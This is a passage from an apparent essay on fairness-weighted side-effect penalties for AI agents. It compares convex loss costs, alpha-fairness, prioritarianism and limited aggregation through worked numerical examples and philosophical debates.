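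Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, use this rate to explain what α does. The rate is above 1 whenever the recipient is poorer and α is positive, so the whole family satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle. They object that α has no apparent meaning apart from its role in the formula, which gives a planner little basis for choosing a value for a hospital or a power grid. A designer can still ask whether a particular exchange looks acceptable, such as taking four units from someone with 80 to give one unit to someone with 20. But accepting that exchange also means accepting four for one between people with 800 and 200, because the rate depends only on the ratio of their levels.

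### The Atkinson index

The equally distributed equivalent of the previous section has a counterpart for welfare. For the alpha-fair family it is

E = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))/n]^(1/(1−α))

and at α = 1 it is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product. Because g is concave, E never exceeds the average. The *Atkinson index* measures how far it falls short:

I = 1 − E/(average welfare).

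If two people have welfare levels of 20 and 80, their average is 50. At α = 1, E is the square root of 20 × 80, which is 40, so the index is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2. At this α, 40 each is as good as 20 and 80, so a society would give up a fifth of its total welfare to get an equal split.

| α | Equally distributed equivalent of 20 and 80 | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 0.10 |
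| 1 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.36 |
| Limit as α grows | 20 | 0.60 |

Rearranging the definition gives E = average × (1 − I), and Cousins uses this identity to interpret alpha-fair welfare as average welfare reduced for inequality. In the running example, action A leaves everyone at 59, while action B leaves an unequal distribution with an average of 59.5. At α = 1 the index for B is 0.0095, so equality would justify lowering the average by up to 0.95 per cent. Choosing A lowers it by 0.84 per cent, from 59.5 to 59, so A ranks narrowly above B.

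The index would make a bad penalty by itself. It is zero whenever everybody has the same amount, so an agent could drive it to zero by reducing all hundred bystanders to 10. Chen and Hooker similarly object that equality, used as a stand-in for fairness, gives no particular priority to the people who have least. The equally distributed equivalent avoids the levelling-down problem because it falls whenever somebody loses and nobody gains.

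### A penalty on lost welfare

To turn g into a side-effect penalty, the designer compares each bystander's transformed welfare with what it would have been at the baseline. The agent then maximises

task reward − λ Σ [g(bᵢ) − g(bᵢ − ℓᵢ)].

Gains still don't count in this penalty, though they would if the agent maximised the sum of g over everyone's welfare. At α = 0, the bracket equals the loss ℓᵢ, so the formula reduces to the additive penalty.

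Nash's bargaining theory instead applies g to the change from the baseline. Chen and Hooker explain that the theory multiplies the bargainers' gains uᵢ − dᵢ, where dᵢ is the default point they fall back on if the talks fail. They warn that an unfair default point can lead to an unfair outcome. The method does not work for bystanders, because the people who matter for the penalty have fallen below their baselines, so their "gains" are negative and have no logarithms.

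For a given baseline, the bracket is a convex cost. It is zero when there is no loss, it increases with the loss, and its slope (b − ℓ)^(−α) rises as the person has less left. Unlike in the previous section, people with different baselines have different cost curves. If one bystander has dropped from 60 to 55 and another from 600 to 550, the penalty at α = 1 puts ten times as much weight on a further loss to the first, although the second has already lost ten times as much. Squared losses would instead put ten times as much weight on a further loss to the second, and which of the two deserves protection is a moral question.

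At α = 1 the bracket becomes log(b/(b − ℓ)), which depends only on the share of her welfare that a person loses. In the running example, where everyone starts at 60, action A has a penalty of 100 × log(60/59) = 1.68 and action B has a penalty of log(60/10) = 1.79, so the agent chooses A. If everyone starts at 600 instead, with the same losses and the same α, the penalties are 100 × log(600/599) = 0.167 for A and log(600/550) = 0.087 for B, so the agent chooses B.

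These penalties are tiny compared with a task reward of 200, because their unit changes with α. To correct for this, the designer can choose a reference level of welfare c and multiply the penalty by c^α, so that a very small loss to a person with welfare c is penalized one for one. This only rescales λ and cannot affect the choice between A and B. With c = 60, the penalties are as follows.

| α | A, baseline 60 | B, baseline 60 | A, baseline 600 | B, baseline 600 |
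|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 100.4 | 71.0 | 31.6 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 100.8 | 107.5 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 101.7 | 300 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With a baseline of 60, the agent picks A once α exceeds about 0.93, but with a baseline of 600, α must reach about 15. At α = 1, raising the baseline from 60 to 62.5 is enough to change the agent's choice from A to B.

At α = 2, the penalty for taking one unit from each of a hundred people is about a hundred times smaller when they start at 600 than when they start at 60. A small task reward may therefore be enough for an agent to go ahead when the bystanders are rich, even if it would leave poor bystanders alone.

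To see how the baseline weakens the transform, set the reference level c equal to the baseline b and expand the cost of a single loss:

b^α · [g(b) − g(b − ℓ)] = ℓ + αℓ²/(2b) + …

The leading term is the plain loss. The next term adds the extra penalty for a large loss and depends on α/b. For losses small compared with the baseline, doubling everyone's baseline therefore has much the same effect as halving α.

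This result is reasonable if the welfare numbers measure how well off people actually are. A person who keeps 550 out of 600 is hardly ruined, and a designer who cares about how much people have left may be content with B. The result is a problem if the 600 just reflects an arbitrary choice of where the welfare scale starts.

### Why malfare is not welfare upside down

Machine-learning researchers face this problem when they build a welfare function from losses, because alpha-fairness requires a positive quantity that people want more of. The obvious conversion subtracts each loss ℓ from a constant β that exceeds the largest loss, and treats β − ℓ as utility. This is harmless for a single group, since minimising the number of mistakes is the same as maximising the number of correct answers.

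With several groups, the choice between measuring errors and measuring correct answers can change the decision. Suppose one classifier errs on 10 per cent of cases in one group and 50 per cent in another, while a second classifier errs on 34 per cent in both. The power mean of the errors at p = 2 is 36.1 per cent for the first classifier and 34 per cent for the second, so a designer who minimises malfare picks the second. Measured by correct answers, the first classifier scores 90 and 50 per cent, with a geometric mean of 67.1, and the second scores 66 on both, so a designer who maximises the Nash product picks the first. Raising α to 2 switches this choice to the second classifier, but no value of α gives the same choice as p = 2 in every case.

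Cousins proves more generally that if loss is converted to utility only by multiplying by one constant and adding another, no fair welfare function ranks options the same way as a fair malfare function, except at the two extremes of the plain average and the worst case. Increasing the added constant β also weakens fairness. The curvature fades, just as it does when everyone's loss grows by the same amount, and the designer ends up minimising the plain sum of losses whatever the value of α. When losses have no upper limit, as with squared prediction error, no finite β keeps all utilities positive.

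The running example is a case of this result. When everyone has the same baseline and nobody gains, remaining welfare is b − ℓ, so the baseline b serves as β. Raising it from 60 to 600 removes most of the difference between the agent's trade-offs and those it would make under the plain sum.

A nonlinear conversion from loss to utility can make the two agree. For example, if utility is 1/ℓ², maximising the harmonic mean of utilities (alpha-fairness at α = 2) is the same as minimising the sum of squared losses. Cousins rejects such conversions because a learning program has to estimate each group's average loss from a sample, and the sample average of a transformed loss does not generally equal the transform of the average loss.

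A designer who already knows each bystander's loss does not face that difficulty. If all bystanders share a baseline b, she can reproduce any power cost exactly by setting g(u) = −(b − u)^p for welfare up to b, which is increasing and concave. But this g depends on the baseline and does not belong to the alpha-fair family. Exponential costs, because of their mirror property, can be reproduced by a g that does not depend on the baseline.

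### Welfare at and below zero

Alpha-fairness requires a meaningful zero. The formula applies only to people whose welfare is positive (or zero, if α is below 1), because the logarithm and most powers of a negative number are undefined. Value functions in reinforcement learning are often negative. In Alamdari and colleagues' workshop experiment, the other agent's score was −123 or −33, depending on whether it got the key back.

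The designer can add a constant to make such scores positive, but the constant helps determine the curvature, and nothing in the workshop determines which constant is right. If she adds 130, the two scores become 7 and 97, and at α = 1 a further point carries about 14 times as much weight at the lower score as at the higher one. If she adds 1,000, the scores become 877 and 967, and the ratio is only about 1.1.

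Even when all welfare is positive, the penalty for total ruin is finite only if α is below 1. With the reference level equal to the baseline b, taking everything from one person adds b/(1 − α) to the penalty, which is 120 for someone who starts at 60 when α = 0.5. The agent would rather take everything from her than take 1 unit from each of 120 people who also start at 60. When α is 1 or more, the penalty grows without limit as a person's welfare approaches zero. At α = 1, a person whose welfare falls from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the penalty, as much as 137 people who each drop from 60 to 59, even though she loses only 0.09 of a unit. A designer may want to protect the destitute this strongly, but only if the welfare scale can reliably distinguish 0.1 from 0.01.

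For α of 1 or more, the penalty is not useful when someone's welfare is exactly zero. If every available action would leave someone with nothing, every action has an infinite penalty, and the agent cannot distinguish ruining one person from ruining fifty. If a bystander has nothing at the baseline, g(bᵢ) is minus infinity and the bracket is undefined. Cousins handles zeros by adding a small amount to everyone's welfare and taking the limit as that amount goes to zero. This makes the equally distributed equivalent well defined, but it is zero whenever anyone has zero welfare, however well off everyone else is.

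Small welfare levels are also hard to estimate accurately enough. In an example from Cousins, everyone in one group has a utility of 1, while each person in another has a utility of 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The geometric mean of the two group averages is √q. If q is 0.0001, the geometric mean is 0.01, but a sample of a thousand people from the second group will contain only zeros about nine times in ten, giving an estimate of 0. An error of 0.0001 in one group's average then becomes an error of 0.01 in the geometric mean. For power means of losses with p of at least 1, Cousins's error bound rules out such magnification.

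Mo and Walrand encountered a version of this problem in their network. For α above 1, their control rule contained the term 1/x^(α−1), which grew very large at rates x below 1 and made the control unstable. They replaced it with 1/(x + 1)^(α−1). The corresponding transform has a slope of 1/(x(x + 1)^(α−1)), which is close to 1/x for small x, so the transform falls only as fast as a logarithm near zero, however large α is. Its optimum still approaches max-min fairness as α grows.

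A simpler fix is to permanently add a fixed amount to everyone's welfare, which makes the penalty for ruin finite at every α. But the added amount works like a higher baseline. In the running example at α = 1, the agent still chooses action A when 2 units are added, but switches to action B when 3 are added.

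## Priority to the heaviest loser or to the worst-off person

In the running example all the bystanders start at 60, so whoever loses the most also ends up with the least. When people start at different levels, convex costs and concave transforms can lead the agent to opposite choices. Suppose Ann has 100 and Ben has 10, and the agent must burden one of them. Ann would lose 20 and keep 80, while Ben would lose 5 and keep 5.

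Suppose an agent must burden either Ann, whose welfare would fall from 100 to 80, or Ben, whose welfare would fall from 10 to 5. With squared losses, the penalty is 400 for burdening Ann and 25 for burdening Ben, so the agent burdens Ben. With the logarithmic penalty on lost welfare, the penalty is log(100/80) = 0.22 for burdening Ann and log(10/5) = 0.69 for burdening Ben, so the agent burdens Ann. The two approaches still disagree at the limit of greater curvature. For powers of losses, the limit is minimax loss, and the agent burdens Ben because his loss of 5 is smaller than Ann's loss of 20. For alpha-fairness, the limit is maximin, and the agent burdens Ann because the lowest remaining welfare is 10 if she bears the burden and 5 if Ben does.

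Minimizing the plain sum of losses also spares Ann. No increasing cost function φ can reverse that choice, because φ(20) is always greater than φ(5). The alpha-fair penalty reverses it once α exceeds about 0.55. A designer who wants the agent to spare Ben therefore has to give it some information about how much people have.

### The priority view

The moral idea behind the concave transform is *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is. Economists had used such functions for decades before Derek Parfit's 1991 Lindley Lecture made the idea prominent among philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025).

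Parfit discussed a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent chooses where two children will live. In the city, the healthy child would have a welfare of 20 and the seriously ill child 10. In the suburb, they would have 25 and 9. Total welfare is higher in the suburb, at 34 against 30. Nagel thought that choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision, but Parfit pointed out that one could choose it without caring about equality, because a gain matters more when it goes to someone who has less. This priority has to be fairly strong to justify choosing the city with these numbers. The sum of the logarithms is still higher in the suburb, and an alpha-fair function ranks the city higher only when α exceeds about 1.9.

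On this view, priority depends on a person's absolute level. Parfit compared this to altitude: people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, whether or not anyone is lower down. Similarly, Ben's 5 units would matter just as much if Ann did not exist. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that something improves when Ann falls to Ben's level, even though nobody gains. A prioritarian can deny this because no gain offsets Ann's loss.

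The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines prioritarianism as ranking outcomes by the sum of g(u) over people, with g strictly increasing and strictly concave, so every alpha-fair function with α above zero qualifies. A designer can use one without accepting Parfit's reasons, since an egalitarian can get the same ranking by subtracting a suitable measure of inequality from total welfare.

A sum of g(u) also meets Cousins's condition that people unaffected by a choice should not influence it, which rank weights violate. Suppose the agent can leave two people with 50 and 100 or with 54 and 90, while a third person far away has 70 either way. Under a generalised Gini function with weights of 3, 2 and 1 from worst-off to best-off, the second option scores higher, by 392 to 390. If the distant person has 10 instead, the first option scores higher, by 230 to 228. With a sum of g(u), the agent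 can compare the options without knowing anything about the distant person.

The legal scholar and philosopher Matthew Adler defends priority to the worse off in terms of people's claims. Each person has a claim to the outcome in which she is better off, and its strength may depend on how much she stands to gain or lose, on her level of welfare, or on both. If a unit of welfare moves from a richer person to a poorer one, both have the same amount at stake, so the poorer person has the stronger claim if level counts at all. The argument doesn't settle the case of Ann and Ben, because Ann has more at stake and Ben has less to live on, and someone still has to decide how to weigh these against each other.

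### The objection from a single person

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) raise a much-debated objection in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. In a later essay, *Equality versus Priority*, they illustrate it with a girl, Cathy, who has an even chance of developing a disability. If her family moves to the city, her welfare will be 60 without the disability and 39 with it. In the suburb, it will be 70 or 30. Her expected welfare is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb.

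A parent who thinks only of Cathy's interests would choose the suburb, but a prioritarian who applies the logarithm to each possible outcome and then takes the expectation would choose the city. The equally distributed equivalents are 48.4 for the city and 45.8 for the suburb. Cathy's possible dislike of the gamble cannot justify choosing the city, because Otsuka and Voorhoeve's measure of welfare already accounts for her attitude to risk. On their measure, a prospect has a higher expected value exactly when somebody deliberating calmly, with all the relevant information, would prefer it for her sake.

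Otsuka and Voorhoeve have a further objection, which applies even if one thinks the city is right for Cathy. Suppose two children would each have 60 in the city. Moving to the suburb would either raise one child to 70 + d or lower one child to 50, with equal probability. In one version, the same child faces both possibilities. In another, the sister might gain and the brother might lose. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the move is much harder to justify in the second version, because the brother bears a risk for his sister's benefit. But the prioritarian sum is the same in both versions. With logarithms, the move becomes acceptable at d = 2 whoever bears the risk.

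Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies with a case about two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at 10 and the other at 80, and nobody knows which is which. The agent can give 10 units to the worse-off man or 11 to the better-off man. Each man's expected benefit is 5 from the first act and 5.5 from the second, yet Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that the agent should help whoever is worse off. Parfit then removes Ted and leaves Tom with the same prospects, an equal chance of being at 10 or 80. He argues that if Tom turns out to be at 10 and gets nothing, Tom has the same complaint as before, and his larger expected benefit answers it no better than it did in the first case.

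Otsuka and Voorhoeve would answer that Tom's interests competed with someone else's in the first case but not in the second. When only one person's interests are at stake, they think it reasonable to weigh her possible futures as she would herself. Porter (2012, *In Defence of the Priority View*) grants that prioritarianism may disregard the unity of an individual's life, but he doubts that this counts against it as a view about justice between people.

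The case against priority seems strongest where an agent affects only one bystander, and a designer who accepts it has little reason to curve the penalty there. The objection applies equally to convex costs, which can also make an agent reject a gamble that is better for the only person affected. Applying g to each person's expected welfare avoids the conflict in Cathy's case but creates other problems under uncertainty. The objection does not weaken the reason for priority where one bystander's loss spares another, as with Ann and Ben.

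### Is priority just diminishing marginal utility?

A utilitarian can also favour giving money to the poor, because a dollar does more for someone who has less money. Suppose Ann's 100 and Ben's 10 were incomes, and welfare were the square root of income. An extra dollar would then raise Ben's welfare about 3.2 times as much as Ann's. This factor is a fact about how income affects welfare. A prioritarian with α = 1 would multiply it by another 3.2, because Ben's welfare is lower by that ratio, and would therefore count an extra dollar for Ben ten times as much as one for Ann.

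Some philosophers, among them John Broome, have asked whether the second factor is really separate. If we define a new measure of welfare as g applied to the old one, the prioritarian sum becomes a plain sum of the new numbers, and the prioritarian looks like a utilitarian who measures welfare differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we must fix the measure of welfare first, on grounds independent of the moral ranking we hope to get. The two measures differ on whether Ann's gain is as large as Ben's, and the new one has to be believable as an account of how much each of them gains. Parfit adds that if the size of a benefit could not be distinguished from its contribution to the goodness of an outcome, egalitarians could not intelligibly disagree with utilitarians either. He assumes that the distinction can be drawn and does not argue for it.

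The reply works only if an independent measure exists. Greaves (2015) observes in *Antiprioritarianism* that prioritarians have had trouble saying precisely what their claim means. Some treat the quantity of welfare as a primitive notion. Others increasingly use von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a scale built so that preferences between gambles match expected values. Greaves argues that the two versions are entirely distinct theories and need different arguments.

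If a designer infers Ben's scores from the gambles he accepts, the scores already reflect his dislike of risk. Transforming them again may be justified, but the designer needs a moral reason, because the scores already include the high value Ben places on his last few units.

### Complaints about the size of a loss

The case for convex costs begins with the person who bears the burden. In T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, an act is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that no one could reasonably reject. A person's reason for rejecting a principle is, roughly, her complaint about what it would do to her. Parfit imagines someone imposing a great burden on you to give small benefits to many people who are much better off. Scanlon and others argue that it would be a poor excuse to say you would have accepted this if you had had an equal chance of being any of these people.

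If complaints grow with losses, Ann's complaint about losing 20 is larger than Ben's about losing 5, but this alone does not justify squaring the losses. A designer could accept that Ann's complaint is four times as large as Ben's and still simply add the complaints together. Or she could compare people one at a time and choose the option whose largest complaint is smallest, as contractualists tend to do, which leads to minimax loss. A convex cost lies between these two approaches, and it needs the extra premise that a large complaint outweighs several small ones of the same total size.

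Larry Temkin considered such a premise in his 1993 book on inequality. He also writes of complaints, and one of his ways of combining them gives extra weight to the larger ones before adding them, just as a convex cost does. But the two philosophers disagree about what people are complaining of. For Temkin, a complaint is about being worse off than other people. If we measure Ben's complaint by his distance from the average, it is 35 when Ann bears the burden and 47.5 when he does. Ann has no complaint, because she is above the average. So counting complaints Temkin's way favours sparing Ben.

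Bargaining theory has solutions that are closer to the loss-based view. Youngsub Chun's equal-loss solution (1988) chooses an efficient outcome at which everyone loses the same amount relative to the best outcome available to her. P. L. Yu's compromise solutions (1973) form a broader family. They minimise the p-norm distance from the *ideal point*, at which everyone gets her best outcome at once. This distance ranks options in the same order as the power mean of the losses.

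Suppose the agent can divide the burden between Ann and Ben. If Ann bears a share t, she loses 20t and Ben loses 5(1 − t). Minimising the sum of losses puts the whole burden on Ben. At p = 2 the best share is t = 1/17, so Ann loses about 1.2 and Ben 4.7. As p grows, the solution approaches Chun's, where t = 0.2 and each loses 4, leaving Ben with 6 and Ann with 96. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of remaining welfare would instead put the whole burden on Ann.

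Yu's ideal point replaces the baseline, so the losses depend on what else the agent could have done. If the agent can only burden Ann or burden Ben, the squared distances are 400 for burdening Ann and 25 for burdening Ben, so it burdens Ben. Now add an option that would leave Ann with 20 and Ben with 50. Ben's ideal rises to 50, so he falls 40 short of it if Ann bears the burden and 45 short if he does. The squared distances become 400 + 1,600 = 2,000 for burdening Ann and 2,025 for burdening Ben, so the agent burdens Ann. The new option changes the choice between the other two even though the agent rejects it, as its squared distance is 6,400. An inaction baseline avoids this as long as new options do not change what would happen if the agent did nothing.

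Any loss-based view inherits any flaws in its baseline. Ann's complaint about losing 20 is equally large whether she earned her 100 or has it because of an old injustice to Ben. If a designer instead took an equal division of their combined welfare as the baseline, 55 each, Ann would lose nothing in either case, while Ben would fall short by 45 or 50. Squared losses would then spare Ben. The usual baseline in a side-effect penalty leaves existing disadvantage in place. That is defensible for a robot with a narrow task that doesn't include correcting the distribution of welfare. It is harder to defend when the robot must burden someone and the penalty steers the burden towards Ben because he has so little to lose.

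### Combining level and loss

The penalty built from g, with its bracket g(b) − g(b − ℓ), is less of a compromise than it looks. It is convex in each person's loss and heavier for the badly off, but it is convex only because a person who loses more has less left. Suppose one bystander has fallen from 100 to 10 and another from 11 to 10. At α = 1 the weight on a further small loss is 1/10 for both, although the first has lost ninety times as much as the second. The penalty therefore does not reflect the view that the size of a loss matters in its own right.

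The logarithmic penalty is also not purely prioritarian. Suppose Ann has 100 and Ben has 10 in the baseline, and the agent's actions swap these levels. A prioritarian who cares only about the pattern of welfare would be indifferent between the two outcomes, because both contain the same levels. The logarithmic penalty is log(100/10) = 2.3 for Ann's loss, and Ben's gain does not reduce it. The penalty therefore still depends partly on the baseline, even when the weights depend on levels.

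Someone who wants both considerations can multiply a convex cost by an explicit weight:

penalty = λ(w₁φ(ℓ₁) + w₂φ(ℓ₂) + … + wₙφ(ℓₙ)).

The weight wᵢ might be bᵢ^(−q), where q sets how much a low baseline counts. With squared losses, the agent spares Ben when 10^q exceeds 16, which means q must be above about 1.2. For a general power p, q must exceed about 0.6p. The designer therefore has to choose p and q together, because raising p favours Ann, and q must then rise too to keep Ben safe.

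| Penalty on each person | Burdening Ann | Burdening Ben | Agent burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ² | 400 | 25 | Ben |
| ℓ²/b | 4 | 2.5 | Ben |
| ℓ²/b² | 0.04 | 0.25 | Ann |
| ℓ²/(b − ℓ) | 5 | 5 | either |
| log(b/(b − ℓ)) | 0.22 | 0.69 | Ann |

Dividing by remaining welfare, b − ℓ, instead of the baseline makes the weight rise as a person loses more. In this example it produces an exact tie.

An explicit weight violates both transfer principles in some cases. Under ℓ²/b, suppose Ann has lost 20 of her 100 and Ben 1 of his 10. Moving Ben's unit of loss to Ann raises the penalty from 4.1 to 4.41, although she would still be better off, with 79 to his 10. If Ben has instead lost 3, moving a unit of loss from Ann to Ben raises the penalty from 4.9 to 5.21, although Ann remains much the heavier loser. Such violations are to be expected, because the weight is a compromise between giving priority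 to larger losses and giving priority to worse-off people. Neither Pigou–Dalton principle can therefore be used to check whether the weights are sensible.

### What the agent has to know

To apply a convex cost, an agent needs only an estimate of each person's loss, on a scale that makes Ann's losses comparable with Ben's. It does not need to know whether either of them is rich or happy. A robot that blocks a corridor, for example, may be able to estimate how long it delays each passer-by and nothing else about them.

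Giving priority to the worst-off person also requires knowing people's levels of well-being, and the literature usually means levels over a whole life. Otsuka and Voorhoeve set zero at a life that is neither better nor worse for the person than never existing, and treat 100 as an uncommonly good life. A value function for a shared kitchen or a grid world doesn't measure lifetime well-being. Someone with a low score in the kitchen may have a better life than anyone else in the building, so an agent that treated her score as her level of well-being would give priority to the wrong people.

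The agent also has to know where zero lies. At α = 1 it compares the fraction of what they have that each person would lose. Ann would lose a fifth, so the agent spares Ben only if it puts his level below 25, where losing 5 units would take more than a fifth. If it mistakenly put his level at 30, it would burden him instead. Such a mistake would not affect squared losses.

It is also easy to confuse levels of utility with changes in utility when setting up the problem. In their proposal to use social welfare functions in AI, Chen and Hooker describe utility as a party's gain or loss from the decision. A concave function of gains favours those who gain least, who may already be well off. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) distinguish levels from changes in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*. Each candidate for a loan or an interview has a baseline utility b and a change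 a if selected, and selection changes social welfare by g(b + a) − g(b). The change a may be negative if b + a stays positive. For a loss of ℓ, a = −ℓ, and the expression equals the bracketed term in the penalty with its sign reversed.

In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, which resembles mortgages that end in eviction, being selected would harm a third of a disadvantaged group. As α rises, the share of the group selected approaches two thirds and goes no higher, because priority for the badly off gives no reason to harm them. Chen and colleagues simplify their analysis by giving all members of a group the same baseline. A designer who can't learn each bystander's baseline might do the same, with one weight for patients in a hospital ward and another for visitors. The weights would be wrong for a destitute visitor or a wealthy patient, but the agent would only need to recognise which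 group a person belongs to, and could reserve its detailed estimates for the losses.

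## Many small losses against one large loss

When an agent chooses between Ann and Ben, it weighs one loss against one other. If it can instead spread a burden over many people, the curvature of the penalty also decides how many small losses outweigh a large one. Under a power cost, N people who lose s each add N·s^p to the penalty, and one person who loses L adds L^p. The two amounts are equal when

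N = (L/s)^p.

The table gives this number for one person who loses 50.

| p | Others lose 25 each | Others lose 1 each | Others lose 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 354 | 11,180 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.25 million | 62.5 billion |

At p = 4, sixteen people losing 25 each would match her loss, but if each person lost only 0.1, it would take more people than are alive.

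With exponential costs, the number of people losing s whose total penalty matches that of one person losing L is (e^(κL) − 1)/(e^(κs) − 1), which depends on the size of the losses as well as their ratio. At κ = 0.1, about 1,402 people who each lose 1 match one who loses 50, but only 65 people who each lose 0.1 match one who loses 5. Under the alpha-fair penalty with a baseline of 60, the number of people losing 1 who match one losing 50 is about 107 at α = 1, 295 at α = 2 and 4,157 at α = 4.

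### Jones and the World Cup

All these numbers are finite, so at any finite curvature enough trivial losses outweigh a grave one. Scanlon argues against this in *What We Owe to Each Other* with a well-known example. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a World Cup match is on, with an hour still to go. Scanlon expects us to say that we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006) quotes the example in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, posted during the 2006 tournament. He thought, perhaps not quite seriously, that it failed as an appeal to common moral convictions.

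Suppose that waiting harms Jones a thousand times as much as the interruption harms each viewer. At p = 1, the agent leaves him there if more than a thousand people are watching. At p = 2 it takes more than a million viewers, and at p = 3 more than a billion. If p exceeds about 3.3, the agent rescues him even if all eight billion people on Earth are watching. With p near 3.3, about ten people would still outweigh him if each stood to lose half as much as he does. A moderately convex cost can therefore give the right answer about Jones. But people who find the case compelling usually think that the size of the audience is irrelevant, whereas under a convex cost a large enough audience would still outweigh him.

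Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, went furthest in this direction. He denied that suffering adds up across people, because many people's minor headaches do not amount to anyone's having a migraine. He also denied that the survival of five people is better than the survival of one other person. If he is right, any penalty that sums losses over bystanders is mistaken, whatever its curvature.

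Most critics of aggregation want something less drastic. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) compares two choices. In the first, you can save one person from death or a larger number from paralysis. In the second, the larger number face only a mild headache. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh the death but that no number of headaches can, a position called *limited aggregation*. Scanlon's explanation is that a smaller harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be morally "relevant" to it.

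*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) turns the idea into a procedure. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to be helped, which is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she is. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The agent then chooses the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

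A simplified penalty of this kind would add up only losses at least a fifth as large as the largest competing loss. Six people who lose 10 each would then outweigh one who loses 50, but no number of people who lose 1 each could.

### Trouble with consistency

When people in the same group face different losses, it is unclear which competing loss to compare each person's loss with. Tomlin calls this the anchoring problem. Suppose an agent can spare one person a loss of 50 or ten people a loss of 10 each. Under the one-fifth rule it spares the ten, by 100 to 50. Now add to each group thirty people who would lose 2 each. The thirty who join the single person are compared with people who would lose 10, so their claims are relevant and add 60 to her side. The thirty who join the ten are compared with the person who would lose 50, so their claims add nothing. The agent now spares the single person's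 group, by 110 to 100, although both groups gained the same number of people with the same losses.

Tomlin also considers comparing every loss with the largest one anywhere in the choice. The thirty newcomers then count on neither side, but, oddly, adding a person with a large loss to a group can make the agent stop sparing that group. Suppose a hundred people would lose 2 each and fifteen others would lose 10 each. The agent spares the hundred, because their losses total 200 and the others' total 150. If someone who would lose 50 joins the hundred, the losses of 2 become too small to count, the group's total falls to 50, and the agent spares the fifteen instead.

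The philosopher Joe Horton raised a further difficulty about merging choices, which Hart (2024) restates with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Four people who would each lose a limb count as much as one who would die, and four who would each lose a finger count as much as one who would become paraplegic. Lost fingers are not relevant to death, so no number of them can outweigh one. A hospital that can treat either one dying patient or five people losing a limb should treat the five. If it can treat either a hundred people facing paraplegia or a thousand losing a finger, it should treat the thousand. Suppose the dying patient and the hundred are now in one ward, and the five and the thousand are in another. The two verdicts together favour the second ward. But the hospital could instead have compared the dying patient with the thousand losing a finger, and the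 hundred facing paraplegia with the five losing a limb, and the first ward would then have won both comparisons.

Hart concludes that every version of limited aggregation must violate this kind of additivity somewhere, but he does not find that devastating. He thinks claims can interact, as players on a football team do. A team can have the better player in every position and still lose, because players affect each other's value.

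Related conflicts arise when an agent decides case by case. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, imagines three choices on successive days, given a view on which twenty arms outweigh one life, twenty fingers outweigh one arm, and no number of fingers outweighs a life:

| | Option the view favours | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
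| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

By Wednesday the agent has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If it had made the opposite choice each day, it would have saved twice as many of each. Wu defends limited aggregation by denying that a series of correct choices must add up to an acceptable outcome. He points out that other familiar views have the same structure. For example, it may be wrong to refuse one more second of pain when that would spare a hundred people an hour of pain each, yet nobody has to accept decades of pain made up of such seconds.

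That reply is awkward for the designer of a machine that will make such choices every day, though it may satisfy a moral philosopher. Sums of convex costs avoid the problem because each bystander's term depends only on her own loss. When two choices affect different people, the penalties for the merged choice are therefore the sums of the separate ones.

The designer might hope to keep some aggregation while ensuring that no number of headaches outweighs one large loss. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) shows how difficult this is. Anyone who denies that a tiny gain to sufficiently many well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off, and who accepts that duplicating the whole population leaves rankings unchanged, has to accept maximin. The proof also uses standard conditions, including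 that an outcome is better if it is better for everybody. But under maximin, a tiny gain to the worst-off justifies a substantial sacrifice by any number of others.

### When one person's loss decides everything

With enough curvature, one loss outweighs any given number of slightly smaller ones. At p = 2, a loss of 50 counts about as much as one loss of 49. It counts as much as a hundred losses of 49 at p = 228, and as much as a million at p = 684. The exponential family reaches the same ratios at κ = 4.6 and κ = 13.8. Under alpha-fairness, a very small gain to someone who has 10 is worth 2^α times as much as the same gain to someone who has 20. At α = 20, that gain outweighs equally small losses to about a million people who have 20 each.

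An agent may abandon its task well before the curvature becomes this extreme. Suppose it has already caused a bystander to lose 49 units by mistake, and finishing a task worth 200 would make her lose one more. With λ = 1, the extra unit adds 1 to the plain sum and 99 to the sum of squares, both less than 200, so the agent finishes under either penalty. At p = 3 the extra unit adds 7,351, so the agent abandons the task.

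Lowering the penalty weight λ fixes this case but makes other cases worse. At p = 3, the agent finishes the task if λ is below about 0.027, but it would then also take 1 unit from each of more than 7,000 previously unharmed people to finish the same task. At p = 4, the corresponding number of people is about 485,000.

### Leximin and threshold rules

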